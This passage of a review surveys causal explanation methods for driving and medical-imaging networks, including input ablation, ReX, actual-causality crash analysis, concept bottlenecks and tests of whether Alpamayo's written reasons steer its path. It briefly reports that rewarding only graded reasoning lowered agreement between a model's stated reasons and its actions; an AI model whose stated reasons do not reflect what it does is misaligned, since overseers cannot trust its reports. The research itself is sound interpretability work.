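In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the procedure to whole categories of information. Their planner combines features from four cameras and a laser scanner with separate inputs that the simulator supplies directly, such as the route, the speed and the traffic lights. They set each input to zero and let the car drive. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences.

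| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.3 |
| Detailed route | 20.6 |
| Target point | 32.6 |
| Traffic lights | 49.7 |
| Camera and laser features | 51.7 |
| Current speed | 88.6 |
| Past speed | 93.9 |
| Map | 94.6 |
| List of obstacles | 94.9 |
| Stop signs | 94.9 |
| Command, such as "turn left" | 96.6 |

Li and colleagues take the small changes at the bottom of the table as a sign that those inputs are insignificant. That conclusion is too strong for obstacles. Obstacles also appear in the camera and laser features, so the planner could avoid them without the obstacle list, just as the driver at the red light would still wait without the car in front. The experiment shows that the planner can do without the list, but not how much it uses the list when it has both the list and the features.

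Altering an input can have a different effect from removing it. Removing either the route or the target point made the car drive very badly, but replacing just one of them with a false version hardly changed its behaviour. The car followed the false directions, even towards the edge of the road, only when both were false. Turning a green light red in the planner's input made the car brake before the stop line. Fixing the speed input at 10 m/s made it accelerate, though it still steered round obstacles.

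Li and colleagues say their work turns the black box into a white one. They tested a single planner in one simulator and produced a useful list of the inputs it depends on, but they show little about how it combines them.

STEEX, by Jacob and colleagues, and OCTET, by Zemni and colleagues, start from a driving network's decision and edit the scene until that decision changes. Li and colleagues class both as counterfactual explanations. The approach is like editing a medical scan until the diagnosis changes, and it needs the same care in checking what else the edit altered.

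### Scenes unlike anything in training

Every method in this section faces the objection that an edited scene may be unlike anything in the network's training data. For example, covering a pedestrian with a black patch of the same shape produces an image that no camera would record. If the network's output then changes, the cause could be the missing pedestrian or the strange patch. Redrawn scans raise the same doubt about why the output changed.

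Roelofs and colleagues have the best evidence on how much this matters, because they also removed the same number of bystanders as causal road users. The figures are averages over all their predictors.

| Road users deleted | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All the causal ones | 0.145 m |
| An equal number of non-causal ones | 0.051 m |
| All the non-causal ones | 0.131 m |

When equal numbers of road users were deleted, deleting causal ones had almost three times the effect of deleting non-causal ones, so the predictions depended on which road users were missing, not only on whether any were. But deleting all the non-causal road users had nearly as large an effect as deleting all the causal ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that scenes with few road users may be rare in the training data. If so, part of the instability they measured is an artifact of the test.

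Removing an object from a picture also leaves a gap that has to be filled. Li, Chan and Chen used network layers that skip the removed pixels and work from those around them. In a scene with a group of pedestrians, removing any one of them produced a high "Go" score, although the others were still in the way. The researchers suspected that the gap was also weakening the network's response to the neighbouring pedestrians. When they painted over each pedestrian by hand and used the network without the special layers, the scores fell, as they should have. The earlier scores had looked convincing because they marked every pedestrian in the group as a risk.

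One remedy is to include edited scenes in the training. Li, Chan and Chen deleted a random object from scenes in which the driver had kept going, assuming the driver would still have kept going without it. This raised their accuracy from 34.4 to 43.0 per cent for crossing vehicles and from 24.7 to 39.8 per cent for parked ones, although it did not always help a simpler version of the network. Roelofs and colleagues found that randomly dropping stationary road users during training reduced the average change in one predictor's error from 0.226 to 0.183 m, and its ordinary forecasts also improved. Li and colleagues masked inputs at random while training their planner, so its training already included missing inputs.

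Any retraining has to happen before the network goes into use, because the resulting explanation describes the retrained network rather than the original. Where retraining is not an option, a removal test needs at least a control like the one in *Causal Agents*. The tester removes something of similar size that should not matter and measures how much the output changes.

Deleting boxes from a list, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did, avoids the patch but can still make the scene unrealistic. If a car has stopped behind a queue, deleting the rest of the queue leaves it standing on an open road for no visible reason. A predictor might reasonably forecast that the car will soon move off, but a test that allows for no change in the forecast would record this as an error. Replacing an element with a realistic alternative, such as swapping a red light for a green one, avoids much of this problem, but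 a pedestrian has no obvious alternative except an empty stretch of road.

### Explaining the danger instead of the network

*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) uses SCMs of traffic to work out what makes a situation dangerous for an automated car. Its main example is poor grip, defined as a coefficient of friction of 0.4 or less between tyres and road. The paper measures danger by how hard the car would have to brake or steer.

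They check whether such a model accounts for how poor grip arises, for instance through rain and cold. They also use it to ask how much poor grip increases the danger, how much of the observed danger it explains, and how far a safety rule would reduce that danger. A rule might, for example, forbid the car to drive in heavy rain at or below freezing. The rule's benefit is the effect of an intervention on the weather in which the car drives. Accident records alone cannot supply this effect, because cautious drivers stay at home on icy days.

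The explanation is about the road, not the car's network. If someone edited the ice out of a camera image and the planned speed stayed at 80 km/h, they would know that the ice had not affected the plan. They would need the model of the road to know whether 80 km/h was too fast.

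## Finding the smallest set of causes behind a single decision or crash

Removing objects from a scene one at a time tests for "but-for" causation, in which A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. This test fails when two pedestrians are blocking the road. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) credit the definition to the philosopher David Lewis and describe two well-known cases where it fails.

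In the first case, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and either match alone is enough to burn it down. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match, so by the but-for definition neither arsonist caused the fire. Actual causality, the theory of what caused a particular event, lets us change other conditions before testing whether the fire depends on a match. If we put out the second match, the fire depends on the first, so the first match is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second.

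In the other case, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Only Suzy's throw is an actual cause, but a causal model can give that result only if it has a variable for which rock hit the bottle. In a model with just the two throws and the broken bottle, this case is indistinguishable from that of the arsonists.

### Necessity, sufficiency and responsibility

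A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this cause affects the outcome. For a lone arsonist k is 0, so the responsibility is 1. Each of the two arsonists has a k of 1 and a responsibility of ½. If five pedestrians block the road and any one of them would stop the car, four have to leave before the fifth matters, so each has a responsibility of 1/5. (Carloni and colleagues print k = 1 for causes whose responsibility is 1. This is a slip, since the formula then gives ½.)

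A network usually produces the same output when given the same input, so whether part of the input was necessary or sufficient for that output has a yes-or-no answer. Patients and roads are less predictable, so Pearl's framework uses a probability of necessity and a probability of sufficiency for them. Carloni and colleagues illustrate both with a garden sprinkler. X is 1 if the sprinkler ran, Y is 1 if the garden got wet, and Y₀ and Y₁ are the values Y would take with the sprinkler off and on.

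- **Probability of necessity:** P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). The sprinkler ran and the garden got wet. How likely is it that the garden would otherwise have stayed dry? Rain makes this less likely.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). The sprinkler was off and the garden stayed dry. How likely is it that the sprinkler would have made it wet? A faulty sprinkler makes this less likely.

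In the earlier example of the drug that saves only resistant patients, everyone who took it and survived was resistant, and 30 per cent of resistant patients die without it. The probability that the drug was necessary for their survival is therefore 30 per cent. The probability of sufficiency is about 2 per cent, the figure given earlier for untreated patients who died.

### The pixels that are enough

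ReX, the tool that picked out an eyeball on a brain scan, looks for a small part of an image that is enough to produce the network's label. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) treat the network as a causal model with two layers. The first layer has a yes-or-no variable for each pixel, showing whether it is visible or masked with a fixed value, usually 0. The second layer has a single outcome variable, which is 1 if the network gives the same label as for the original image. An explanation is a set of pixels that preserves the label when all other pixels are masked, and every pixel in the set is needed to do so.

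ReX searches for such a set in six steps.

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the network with each combination of rectangles visible, which takes 14 runs besides the original image.
3. Score each rectangle by its responsibility for the label, and drop any that score 0.
4. Cut the remaining rectangles into four and repeat, until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels. If the label needs two rectangles together, keep one visible while cutting up the other.
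5. Start again from different random cuts, perhaps 20 times, and average the scores.
6. Mask the whole image, then uncover pixels from the highest score down until the label returns.

The last step guarantees that the pixels are sufficient but not that the set is as small as possible. Finding a minimal set would take far too long, as Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) note in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. On ordinary photographs, the explanations cover 3 to 5 per cent of the image on average. In a picture of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus", while the front tyre was enough only when combined with a sliver of the rear one.

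The scores in ReX's heat maps use a different definition of responsibility from the formula above. Chockler and colleagues define a part's "sufficient responsibility" as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it. In an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part scores 1 if it is sufficient by itself and 1/5 if the smallest such set has five parts. The two measures can rank the same situations in opposite orders.

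| Situation | 1/(1 + k) | Sufficient responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two rectangles is enough | ½ | 1 |
| The label needs both rectangles | 1 | ½ |

(The pseudocode in Chockler and colleagues' paper follows the first column, but their definition and worked example follow the second.)

Chockler and colleagues also assume that pixels do not cause one another. This is true of image files, because covering one part of a photograph leaves the rest unchanged, even though neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. However, the masked images are unlike anything in the training data, which raises the same doubt as deleting objects from street scenes.

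A sufficient set need not be necessary. If someone covered the rear tyre, the network might still recognise the bus from other parts. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show that every sufficient set overlaps with every necessary one if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that uncovering more pixels never undoes the label. Otherwise, masking the necessary set would leave the sufficient one visible, and the label would survive. For other classifiers, the two sets can have no pixels in common.

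### ReX on medical scans

In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) tested ReX on a network that detects brain tumours in MRI slices from 110 patients. For the slices that the network correctly classified as showing a tumour, they compared the explanations with a radiologist's outlines. A common measure of such a match is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the combined size of the two areas. Their main measure was their own penalised version, which averages the Dice coefficient with a score for how close together the two areas are and another for how similar they are in size. A perfect match scores 1 on both measures.

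| Tool | Penalised Dice coefficient | Dice coefficient | Separate areas per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.55 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.33 | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.16 | 2.4 |

Grad-CAM, a common tool for medical images, uses the network's internal values, while the others need only its outputs. RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the results. ReX's lead is useful to a doctor who wants one place to look, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness. If a network classified a scan based on the eyeball, a faithful explanation would have a Dice coefficient of 0. Blake and colleagues ran every tool on its default settings, apart from the number of altered images, and most of those defaults suit everyday photographs.

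ReX's results depend heavily on what replaces the masked pixels. In *3D ReX*, Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) extended the tool to whole brain scans and tried it on a stroke detector with 97 per cent accuracy, trained and tested on 1,236 people. Masking with the value 0 gave explanations close to the stroke damage, masking with patches from a healthy brain gave explanations in a different place, and masking with an average value gave none they could interpret. They illustrate the method with one patient and say a large-scale numerical evaluation has yet to be done.

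Keeping 0 because it points to the damage would assume that the network uses the damage, which the explanation is supposed to test. The network could instead have learned to tell the scan collections apart, since the stroke scans came from one and the healthy scans from another. Navaratnarajah and colleagues aligned all the scans to the same template to reduce differences between the collections, but alignment does not remove differences in contrast or noise.

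A label of "no tumour" is harder to explain. Chockler and Halpern (2024) point out in *Explaining Image Classifiers* that a tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, so no pixel matters more than another in explaining its absence. They suggest that a good explanation would include the most likely tumour sites, with pixel values that make a tumour there improbable.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* uses ReX to edit scans without an image generator. For a scan labelled healthy, the method finds the most similar scan labelled diseased and takes the pixel values from the diseased scan's ReX explanation. It then shifts the values inside a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards those pixel values, enlarging the rectangle if necessary, until the label changes. With limits on how different the edited image could look, this worked for 85 per cent of 560 brain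 images and 67 per cent of 277 skin images. A GAN and a diffusion model changed the images much more, but at looser limits both had higher success rates on the skin images.

The researchers do not require the edits to look like disease, because they want to find out what the network classifies as a tumour. A small grey smudge that changes the label would be useful to someone auditing the network, but a clinician might take it for a picture of early disease. The researchers have not yet tested the images with clinicians.

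### Two ways to explain a crash

Two 2026 papers from King's College London and Rice University apply the same theory to a simulated car steered by a neural network. The car has to reach the end of a track without hitting any obstacles. Elimelech and colleagues published the first paper in June, and Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues published the second, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, in October.

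The causal model again has two layers. The first has a variable for each obstacle, which is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it has been removed. The second is the outcome O, which is 1 if the car crashes into the same obstacle as in the original run. The network, the steering and the car's motion lie between the two layers, and the researchers learn about them only by running the simulator.

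- A **sufficient explanation** is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track.
- A **necessary explanation** is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original track changes the outcome.

In Yaacov and colleagues' example, the car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient for the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore changes nothing, as with one of the arsonists. Removing 1 and 3 together does change the outcome, so they form a necessary explanation, although the two of them alone would not reproduce the crash. (Removing 6 would obviously prevent a crash into 6, so the researchers set that answer aside.)

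Removing obstacle 5 need not prevent the crash, even though it belongs to both sufficient sets. It would have to if these were the only sufficient sets and extra obstacles never prevented a crash. But an extra obstacle can easily prevent one by making the car swerve earlier, so the effect of obstacles on crashes is not monotonic.

Yaacov and colleagues recommend sufficient explanations for reproducing a failure and necessary ones for avoiding it. An engineer could keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6, vary the rest and collect more crashes of the same kind, which helps when crashes are rare. But the definition of a sufficient explanation covers only the track with everything else removed, so the engineer has to test each new arrangement in the simulator.

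Elimelech and colleagues had to adjust a theory previously used for images in two ways. A network receives a whole image at once, but a car meets obstacles one by one, so their explanations include only obstacles that the car observed. They also found that recording only "crash" or "no crash" was too coarse. In one run, the car still crashed after they removed the second obstacle, but it hit a different one, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash.

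### Searching with a simulator

The number of possible combinations doubles with each added obstacle, so both papers rank the obstacles first instead of testing every combination. The program removes random groups of obstacles, keeps the groups whose removal changes the outcome, and discards any that contain a smaller such group. An obstacle's estimated responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group it belongs to. This matches 1/(1 + k) because the group consists of the obstacle and k others.

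To find a sufficient explanation, the program adds obstacles to the empty track in order of responsibility until the crash recurs. To find a necessary one, it removes them from the full track in the same order until the outcome changes. In both cases, it then searches the resulting set for a smaller one.

Elimelech and colleagues tested the sufficient version on 32 crashes. The median explanation contained two or three obstacles, even on tracks with 15. The guided search with its final trimming step found equally small sets. The next table gives the median number of simulator runs, including the 200 used to estimate responsibility.

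| Obstacles on the track | Every combination | Guided search with trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search outperforms the exhaustive search only on the more crowded tracks, and even there the comparison overstates its advantage, because the exhaustive search keeps testing every combination after it finds an explanation. For a car that observed ten obstacles, a search that tried small sets first and stopped at the first explanation would find a set of three in at most 176 runs.

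Yaacov and colleagues compared their guided search for necessary explanations with this better baseline, which tries sets in order of size and stops at the first success. They used 1,500 crashes on tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles, in the simple LiteRacer simulator and the more realistic MetaDrive, and did not let the search remove the obstacle the car had hit. The guided search needed fewer runs in all 75 combinations of track and obstacle count, but the saving varied widely. The guided search took 66 runs instead of 300 on one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, but 324 instead of 340 on a curved MetaDrive road with 19.

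### Changing the scene so that the car gets through

A necessary explanation also narrows the search for a counterfactual scene, one close to the original in which the crash does not happen. Yaacov and colleagues used a third of their simulator runs to find necessary sets and the rest to move the obstacles in those sets at random, leaving the other obstacles in place. They compared this method with DeCaF, which learns a model of the car's behaviour from earlier successes and failures and uses it to guide the search, and with random search, which tries altered versions of the scene and keeps the closest one without a crash.

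In LiteRacer, the necessary-explanation method and random search succeeded every time, while DeCaF sometimes failed. MetaDrive was harder. The table gives the MetaDrive results for 19 obstacles, with 20 crashes for each road. Each cell lists the results for the necessary-explanation method, DeCaF and random search, in that order.

| Road | Success with 100 runs (%) | Distance from original scene, 400 runs | Minutes, 400 runs |
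|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 90 / 70 / 80 | 0.19 / 0.21 / 0.36 | 15 / 21 / 13 |
| Straight | 70 / 25 / 30 | 0.21 / 0.39 / 0.42 | 7 / 8 / 7 |
| Mixed | 80 / 45 / 50 | 0.13 / 0.22 / 0.29 | 12 / 15 / 10 |

With 400 runs, the new method still had the highest success rate in every MetaDrive setting. Across both simulators, its scenes were closer to the original than DeCaF's in 74 of 75 settings, counting only crashes where all three methods succeeded. On LiteRacer tracks with 19 obstacles, the new method took 8 to 19 minutes, about the same as random search, while DeCaF took 15 to 25 minutes.

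Some of the gain in closeness probably comes from moving fewer obstacles, regardless of which ones are moved. A random search limited to two or three obstacles at a time would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right ones. The sets were probably also rough at the smallest budget, since a third of 100 runs is 33, and the full search for a necessary explanation always averaged at least 52.

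### Another crash also counts as a change

The definition of a necessary explanation is weaker than the word "avoidance" suggests. O becomes 0 whenever the car no longer fails in the original way, so removing obstacles 1 and 3 would count even if the car missed obstacle 6 and hit obstacle 8. The success rates are similarly ambiguous, because Yaacov and colleagues describe the goal as a scene in which the car passes but define success as avoiding the original failure. Requiring the car to complete the track would fix this with no extra computation per run, since the simulator already reports whether it did.

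An explanation can also omit the most important cause, because both papers hold the shape and width of the track fixed and identify only obstacles as causes. If the car crashed because a bend was too tight for its speed, the explanation would still list obstacles and leave the bend as an unstated condition.

The listed obstacles are causes of a crash in the simulated world, and the network is one step between them and the crash. The list does not show whether the network was at fault, because obstacles 3, 5 and 6 might have left a gap that any competent driver could use, or no gap at all. Running a different controller through the same scene would help to distinguish these cases, but neither paper does this to explain a crash.

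Treating the obstacles as independent is reasonable when they are fixed objects on a track. In traffic, one road user's behaviour often depends on another's. If a van brakes because a cyclist has swerved, deleting the cyclist should also stop the van from braking. A two-layer model leaves the van's recorded movements unchanged, so the van still brakes. The model also omits the order of events, which distinguished Suzy's throw from Billy's. Elimelech and colleagues plan to use deeper models that represent time.

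The methods also need a simulator that can replay the crash hundreds of times, and for a crash on a real road, someone would first have to reconstruct the scene. Both papers assume that the same scene always produces the same run. Real sensors and tyres behave less consistently, so the same three obstacles might cause the crash in only nine runs out of ten. Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency would then have to replace the yes-or-no definitions, and each candidate set would need many runs instead of one.

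## Named concepts and written reasons between input and decision

The crash explanations treat the driving network as a black box between the obstacles and the outcome. Some systems have an intermediate step that people can read. A network for chest X-rays may first score a list of concepts, such as "fluid around the lung" and "enlarged heart", and a driving network may write "slow down for the pedestrian ahead" before it plans a path. The concepts or the sentence explain the decision only if they are a mediator, meaning that the input changes them and they in turn change the decision.

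### A concept that the decision barely uses

Suppose two networks receive the same X-ray. Both give "fluid" a score F of 1 and output a risk of 0.7. In the first, the risk is 0.1 + 0.6·F. In the second, it is 0.1 + 0.1·F + 0.5·s, where s is an unnamed signal taken directly from the image that happens to equal F on every ordinary scan.

Because comparing scores and risks can't tell the two networks apart, the tester holds the scan fixed, sets F to 0 by hand and runs the rest of each network. The first network's risk falls to 0.1, but the second's falls only to 0.6 because most of the effect bypasses the concept. To test a written reason in the same way, the tester keeps the camera images, replaces the sentence and checks whether the planned path follows the new wording.

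Passing the test shows that the decision depends on F, but it doesn't show that F represents fluid. If F responds to a chest drain, the label "fluid" is wrong, even if the decision depends strongly on F. Checking the label requires editing the scan, as was done to separate the drain from the collapsed lung.

Mediation tests also work on parts of a network that have no names. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal value from the second run into the first, and computes the remaining layers. The resulting change in the first run's output is the indirect effect through that part. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues that used mediation analysis to examine bias in language models, with individual neurons among the mediators.

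### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts from the image, then predicts the decision from the concept scores alone. The image therefore has no direct effect on the decision, and a doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and rerun the second step.

This still does not show which concepts produce the effect. Scores are decimals, so a network can pass on information through the difference between 0.01 and 0.04 even when the concept is absent. Rountree and colleagues tested a bottleneck model on photographs of 200 bird species, where it predicted 112 attributes, such as "has yellow belly", with 97.7 per cent accuracy. They then set each attribute to absent in turn and measured how far the species scores moved. Only 41.6 per cent of the movement came from attributes the bird had. The rest came from attributes it lacked, whose scores should have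 been near zero already. An accurate list of the attributes present would therefore explain the classification poorly.

Their alternative, CCW-Net, freezes a trained network up to its last internal layer and adds a new final part. An encoder produces one vector per concept. The vector's length shows the degree to which the concept is present, and its direction can encode how the concept appears. A second component, h, combines the vectors into an output, to which a vector of length zero contributes nothing.

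Training adds penalties meant to make the concepts have the right effects on the output. Let M be all the concept vectors for an input, and let Δⱼ be the change in output when concept j alone goes from zero to its actual value.

- **Sufficiency:** h(0) plus the Δⱼ of the concepts present should equal the expert's output.
- **Independence:** h(M) − h(0) should equal the sum of all the Δⱼ.
- **Necessity:** replacing an absent concept's vector with one typical of its presence should leave h(M) unchanged.

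An optional penalty also prevents a few of the concepts present from accounting for all the effect. The researchers tested the method on a simulated aircraft following another and on a car-racing game. They measured the effects by swapping concept vectors between similar test inputs. The table gives the percentage of the effect that came from concepts that were present.

| Task | Concepts | Earlier concept model | CCW-Net without the penalties | CCW-Net with the penalties |
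|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following an aircraft | 4 | 50.0 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Racing game | 3 | 33.1 | 87.5 | 89.8 |
| Bird species | 112 | 41.6 | 91.3 | Not tried |

In the two control tasks, the earlier models did no better than they would have with the effect spread evenly over all the concepts. Most of the improvement comes from the new final part's design, since the penalties add only 2 to 6 points and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Concept accuracy was again a poor guide to how much of the effect came from concepts that were present. When the researchers made 10 per cent of the concept labels wrong in a separate set of aircraft runs, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent, but the share from present concepts fell from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent.

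The necessity penalty would be a mistake in medicine because it trains the network to ignore a concept that someone switches on. This may be harmless when the concepts exclude each other, as "left" and "straight" do, but a doctor who adds "fluid" because the network missed it needs the diagnosis to change. None of the three tasks used medical data.

The results also apply to the new final part rather than the network it replaced. In the racing game, CCW-Net had a squared error of 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier model, although the researchers judged by eye that both could complete the task.

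### Concepts that influence one another

In an ordinary bottleneck model, correcting one concept does not change the others. Suppose the risk is 0.1 + 0.2·H + 0.6·F, where H is 1 if the heart is enlarged and F is 1 if there is fluid. A patient with both has a risk of 0.9, and setting H to 0 lowers it to 0.7. If a failing heart caused both the enlargement and the fluid, 0.7 may be correct. But if the modeller adds an arrow from H to F, and this patient would have had no fluid without the enlarged heart, then F also falls to 0 and the risk is 0.1.

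Causal concept models include such arrows. Rountree and colleagues mention several methods that impose or discover a causal structure over learned concepts, including two from 2025, the causal concept graph models of Dominici and colleagues and the causally reliable bottleneck models of De Felice and colleagues. Both 0.7 and 0.1 correctly give what a network would output under its own equations. Which one describes the patient depends on the arrow, and neither the network's accuracy nor a successful edit can establish whether the arrow is right.

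*Interpretable Neural System Dynamics* (D'Elia, 2025) distinguishes opacity from a lack of causal reliability. A network is opaque when people cannot follow what it represents or how it computes, and causally unreliable when it does not track real-world mechanisms. A network with readable concepts can still rely on a coincidence. D'Elia proposes learning the concepts first, then a causal graph among them, then equations for how they change over time. The planned application is a freight terminal, where the graph would help to decide whether lorry congestion delays the trains or slow cranes delay both lorries and trains. The proposal has no results yet.

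In medical imaging, "causal" often describes how a model is built. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) ranks 11 concepts by their contribution to the predicted disease, using weighted links in a causal graph. It scores the explanations by how many of the concepts in the radiologist's report appear among the top one to five. A high score means the network and the radiologist list the same findings. Showing that the diagnosis depends on the concepts to the degree claimed would require editing them.

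In the doctoral thesis *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) looks for causes among features that have no names. One chapter adds to an image network a module that uses how features occur together in medical images. Carloni concludes that a network can exploit "weak causal signals" in these images without prior information, and that the module improves both performance and explanations. However, co-occurrence is only observational evidence, and better accuracy would not show which feature caused the other, if either did.

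### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons

A vision-language-action model (VLA) for driving takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short text, and outputs a path for the next few seconds. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 writes what its developers call a chain of causation, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side."

According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the text in existing training datasets often recommended caution without naming a decision, cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, or explained an action by something that happened after it. The developers wanted better training text, so they used a stricter procedure to produce new labels.

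1. Find a moment shortly before the human driver changes speed or direction, typically by half a second.
2. From the two seconds of video before that moment, list whatever might bear on the decision, such as a red light or a cyclist.
3. Watch the next six seconds and choose the driver's first decision from a fixed list of seven for speed and eight for steering.
4. Write a sentence that links the decision to items from step 2.

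Human annotators produce roughly a tenth of the labels for the dataset's 700,000 video segments, and large models such as GPT-5 produce the rest. GPT-5 also graded the labels by answering true-or-false questions about them, and it scored the new labels 132.8 per cent higher on cause and effect than free-form text. GPT-5 was partly grading its own output, but its grades agreed with human grades 92 per cent of the time.

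"Causation" here refers to what the sentences describe, which is an observer's account of why a human driver acted. Nobody changed the scene to check that account. Under one rule, annotators cite a stopped car ahead instead of the red light when the driver is not first in the queue, although, as in the earlier Honda recordings, the driver would have had to stop anyway. The sentences explain the driver's actions, not the network's, and the network learns to produce similar sentences by imitation.

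Training on the sentences improved the driving. In the main comparison, two small versions of the model learned from the same video segments, one with the sentences and one with only the paths. On difficult scenes, the sentences reduced the average error of the closest of six proposed paths from 0.994 to 0.868 m. In 75 simulated scenarios, a model with the sentences left the road in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent without them. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

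The researchers ran an experiment, but they intervened on the training data, so the result does not show whether the sentence written at a junction guides the path there. Learning to write such sentences may instead have improved the internal layers that the path also depends on, in which case the car would drive just as well if it wrote nothing.

### Words and paths that agree

*Alpamayo-R1* also reports how often the text and the path agree. A program translates the path into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. It gives a score of 1 if both speed and direction match and 0 otherwise. After training on the labels, the average score was 0.62.

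The developers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. When they rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another AI model, the grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the reasoning's agreement with the car's path fell to 0.53. When they also rewarded agreement, it rose to 0.85 and the grade stayed at 4.5.

The text and the path could agree perfectly without the text causing the path. Training could produce this agreement by adjusting the path to match the text, the text to match the path, or both to match something else in the network. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes designs in which the text and the path come from the same visual features and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. The survey calls for intervention tests.

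Alpamayo's design lets the text affect the path but doesn't require it to. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, explain that in the later version, Alpamayo-1.5, the component that draws the path can use stored representations of the images and the car's past motion as well as the text. Information can therefore bypass the text, as it can bypass the readable step in the second X-ray network. They estimated how much each part of the language model matters for the path and found that in the late layers the importance is divided among images, text and past motion.

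The main experiment made the model smaller by removing parts of it. With 30 per cent of the parameters gone, only one method kept the reasoning intact, and it also preserved driving performance much better than the others. This does not establish that the reasoning steers the car, because the text and the path share layers, and damage to those layers is a confounder that can spoil both at once.

### Editing the sentence

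*Alpamayo-R1* reports no test in its main text that changes the written reason while holding the scene fixed. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. It excludes OmniDrive because that model's planner never receives the text, so the text cannot be a mediator.

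For each scene, they let the model write its text, replaced that text, and had the model plan again from the same images. Any rewording might disturb the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between two paths. The experiments covered 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV, with three runs of each. The table gives the average effect in metres, and its last column shows how far the path moved when the cameras were blanked instead.

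| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
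| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text to be present, but its meaning has less effect. Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but changing the decision it stated moved the path by about half a metre or more. What the sentence says is therefore a model-level cause of the path in Alpamayo-1.5. The deletion result suggests that the model's own sentence usually adds little to what the planner already gets from the images.

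Manalu and colleagues say that Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, that the released Alpamayo-R1 was not, and that the two models do not otherwise differ. If so, reinforcement learning may explain why Alpamayo-1.5's path responds more consistently to the wording. The reward for agreement is an obvious candidate, but the comparison does not isolate its effect.

The researchers call the coupling weak because even the largest effect in Alpamayo-1.5 is only 19.5 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is questionable because a car that perfectly followed a change from "nudge right" to "nudge left" might move by only a metre or so, whereas a change from "stop" to "accelerate" could move it by tens of metres. A better comparison would be with the path of a car that carried out the edited sentence. The distance measure also ignores direction, so a car that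 swerved further right after "nudge left" would count as responding to the text.

A planner that ignores a false sentence may be safer than one that follows it. One of the edits replaces "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" with a statement that the path is clear. If the car then drove on, that would show that its written reasons affect its driving, but the car would also hit the pedestrian. Edits that conflict with the images therefore test both whether the text has any influence and whether the images can override it. Scenes in which either of two manoeuvres is safe, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, would test the text's influence separately.

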